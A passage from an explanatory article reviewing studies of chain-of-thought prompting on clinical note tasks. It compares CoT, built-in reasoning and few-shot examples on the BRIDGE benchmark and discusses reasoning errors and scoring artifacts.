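Models write more about difficult notes and also get them wrong more often, which may partly explain why longer CoT responses were less accurate. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because it would also have lowered the scores of direct answers to the same notes, and those fell much less as CoT responses got longer.

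Two other explanations remain. Written reasoning may do more harm on difficult notes, whatever its length, because those notes contain more that a model could misread. A model may also write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, as in the experiments with distractors. The groups with the longest responses would then contain more than their share of CoT's failures, but not of the failures of direct answers.

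Wu, Gu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern across models. Among 21 large models released in 2025, those that wrote more under CoT tended to classify texts more accurately. Many of the models that wrote most were reasoning models, which tended to be more accurate anyway. A longer response can therefore indicate a better model or, within one model, a harder note. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a user asked for more or less reasoning.

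Wu, Xie and colleagues also measured how closely the reasoning kept to the note. They used a program to find the medical concepts in both texts, then calculated two measures:

overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either

coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the note

Suppose a note contains ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of them from the note. The overlap is 6 of the 12 distinct concepts, or 50%, and the coverage is 6 of the note's 10, or 60%. When either measure was high, answers were more accurate and the loss from CoT was smaller.

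CoT may therefore do less harm when a model works from the facts in the note. But direct answers were also more accurate on the same notes, so part of the pattern comes from those notes being easier. Telling a model to quote the relevant findings before it reasons might help, but the correlation doesn't show that it would.

Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt", for platelet count, were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. Wu, Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that CoT is fragile with measurements and shorthand. However, they compared right and wrong answers within CoT and did not compare CoT with direct answering, so tasks that involve many laboratory values may be harder with either prompt.

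### Invented facts and omissions

To find out what went wrong in the reasoning, Wu, Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check four models' responses on three tasks, one on predicting death in hospital and two on diagnosis. It looked for claims that the note or medical knowledge didn't support, omissions of important facts, and incomplete reasoning. The table gives the percentage of responses with each fault:

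| Fault | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Omissions | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

Wu, Xie and colleagues' three general-purpose models made unsupported claims far more often than any other error, and omissions were a serious problem only for Me-LLaMA, although the paper describes both as the main faults. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current. This mistake is easy to miss because the condition does appear in the note.

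The clinician agreed with at least 97% of the faults o3 flagged. This suggests that o3 raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many faults o3 missed. The figures also don't measure how much of the loss these faults caused. A direct answer contains no reasoning to inspect, so a model might make the same mistake without it being visible. An invented detail may also have no effect on the final answer.

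### Whether the scoring explains the loss

A CoT response can lose marks because the scoring program can't find the answer in it. When this happened, Wu, Gu and colleagues assigned a random label on tasks with a fixed set of labels and treated the answer as empty on other tasks. CoT made readable answers less common for 62 models.

Unreadable answers explain little of the stronger models' losses. The share of GPT-4o's answers that the program could read fell from 99.2% to 98.7% with CoT, which could account for at most about half a point of its 3.5-point loss. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose slightly, but the model still lost about three points. BioMistral's share fell from 90.6% to 24.4%, so its loss mostly reflects a failure to follow the format.

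The average also combines several measures that CoT could affect in different ways:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct labels. It applies to tasks such as classification and judging whether one statement follows from another.
- **F1** combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items that the model found. On the extraction tasks, an item counts only if all its details are right, such as a symptom and whether the patient still has it.
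- **ROUGE** measures how many words and phrases a response shares with a reference answer. It applies to summaries and replies to patients.

GPT-4o's score of 44.2 is therefore not the percentage of answers it got right. With direct answers, it scored 69.2 on classification and 16.8 on replies to patients, where the best model reached only 18.4. A reply that advises taking a tablet "at mealtimes" could lose marks because the reference answer has "with food". Wu, Gu and colleagues contrast DeepSeek-R1's score of 44.2 with its 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but part of that gap comes from these stricter measures.

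If CoT changed how models worded their replies or the exact phrases they extracted, the average score could fall even if they understood the notes as well as before. We also can't tell from the overall loss whether classification got worse. Wu, Gu and colleagues chart the effect of CoT by task type for 12 models, but their detailed tables give scores by task type only for direct answers.

### Models that reason anyway

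Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason before they answer under either prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure how much reasoning helps them. DeepSeek-R1's 2.1-point loss is the effect of asking for a written analysis on top of that reasoning.

Some Qwen3 models allow a better test because they can run with built-in reasoning on or off. Wu, Gu and colleagues tested eight sizes both ways, and with the direct prompt all eight scored higher with reasoning on, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. These are three of the sizes:

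| Model | Direct answer, reasoning off | CoT prompt, reasoning off | Direct answer, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 |

The CoT prompt was a poor substitute for the reasoning these models had learned in training. When built-in reasoning was on, adding the prompt lowered scores for seven of the eight model sizes.

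Because these are direct-prompt results, the benchmark's tables also break them down by kind of task. Averaged over the six sizes from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, built-in reasoning changed the scores as follows:

| Kind of task | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Finding terms such as symptoms and drugs | +8.2 |
| Classifying texts | +4.5 |
| Extracting events and their details | +4.3 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | +2.5 |
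| Judging whether one statement follows from another | +1.5 |
| Summarizing | −0.7 |
| Replying to patients' questions | −1.7 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | −5.7 |

Classification and both kinds of extraction improved at all six sizes, while similarity ratings and replies to patients got worse at all six. The decline in replies may only reflect different wording, but that doesn't explain the decline in similarity ratings, which have fixed labels. Rating similarity is largely a matter of judgment, and reasoning often fails to improve judgment tasks on benchmarks too.

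These results make it hard to blame the losses from CoT on reasoning in general. Training may have taught the Qwen3 models to notice and correct their own mistakes, which an instruction to work step by step doesn't do. They also finish reasoning before they begin the formatted answer, so the two are less likely to get mixed up. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Wu, Xie and colleagues provide strong evidence against using CoT prompts for tasks like these, at least with models released up to September 2025. Their evidence against using a reasoning model is much weaker.

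### Five worked examples

Wu, Gu and colleagues also gave the same 95 models five examples of each task, picked at random from outside the test set. Each example contained a text and its correct answer, but no reasoning. Scores rose for 91 of the models, and 64 improved by more than 20% of their original score.

| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 40.5 | 55.5 |
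| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 14.2 | 13.3 | 33.1 |

This reverses the pattern on early math benchmarks, where written steps helped far more than examples without reasoning. A hospital that chose a prompting method by its ranking on those benchmarks would have chosen the wrong one.

Some of the gain comes from showing models the required format. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, gave readable answers 56.1% of the time without examples and 95.7% of the time with them. But almost all of GPT-4o's answers were readable without examples, so format can account for very little of its 8.4-point gain.

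The four models that got worse with examples were all reasoning models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Two of them also gave readable answers much less often. Larger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, benefited from examples.

The examples helped most with extraction tasks. Wu, Gu and colleagues suggest that such tasks need examples to clarify their definitions and criteria. If a note describes "severe chest pain on exertion", for instance, one hospital may record the symptom as "chest pain" and another as "severe chest pain". Both are reasonable, but only one matches the answer key.

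Examples helped less with assigning codes from standard medical systems, where scores stayed around 15 even with five examples. These systems have far too many codes for five examples to cover.

### Methods that add information and methods that ask for reasoning

The two results are consistent if we distinguish prompting methods that add information about the task from those that only ask for more reasoning. Worked examples show which details to include and where one label ends and another begins. "Solve it step by step" adds no such information. It can help a model use what it already has, but it can't supply a local convention that neither the note nor the instructions mention.

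A simple calculation shows how much a few examples can do. Suppose that two equally common conventions give different answers for 30% of notes. A model that doesn't know which one applies has to guess on those notes, so even with perfect reasoning it will be right only 85% of the time on average. If one informative example is enough to identify the convention, the chance that five random examples include one is

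1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

A convention that matters in only 1% of notes has a 5% chance of appearing in the examples. A few random examples therefore convey common conventions well but usually miss rare exceptions, which belong in the instructions.

The distinction also fits the results on functions from real software projects, where examples and signatures helped more than CoT. The distinction isn't absolute, because examples can also demonstrate a way of reasoning.

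The examples that improved scores on BRIDGE came from the same datasets as the test questions, so they reflected the same annotators' habits. Someone who wants a similar gain would need correct answers for a few of their own documents, and examples from another hospital might lead the model to follow the wrong convention. Part of the gain may also come from matching the answer key in ways that a doctor wouldn't care about, though these matches matter more if the output feeds a database that requires exactly those labels.

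Wu, Xie and colleagues didn't test CoT together with worked examples. This matters because in Sprague and colleagues' test of assigning people to jobs, CoT lowered scores without an example but raised them when both the CoT and direct-answer prompts included one. Examples might similarly turn the clinical loss into a gain. CoT with examples would still have to beat examples alone, which is a much higher standard than beating a direct answer without examples.

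They also left out self-consistency, which might remove invented facts that appear in only a few chains of reasoning.

### Beyond the clinic

Results from other kinds of work vary too much to extend the clinical finding to all documents. CoT helped considerably with the questions about civil procedure, but built-in reasoning added little when a model classified bank customers' messages, perhaps because a legal question can require applying several rules in sequence, while a message about a lost card mostly needs the right label.

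BRIDGE includes some tasks that resemble customer service, such as directing a patient's question to the right hospital department. Banks and shops that sort messages have similar conventions about who handles what, so worked examples seem promising there. However, this is an extrapolation from clinical tasks, and the size of the gain elsewhere can't be inferred from the clinical results.

Contracts, financial reports and survey answers would need their own tests, and each can involve more than one kind of task. For example, finding the renewal date in a contract is extraction, while working out whether a customer has missed the cancellation deadline requires applying a rule and doing a calculation. A single average over both tasks could hide a loss on the first and a gain on the second, as the clinical average hides the differences between classifying notes and rating their similarity.
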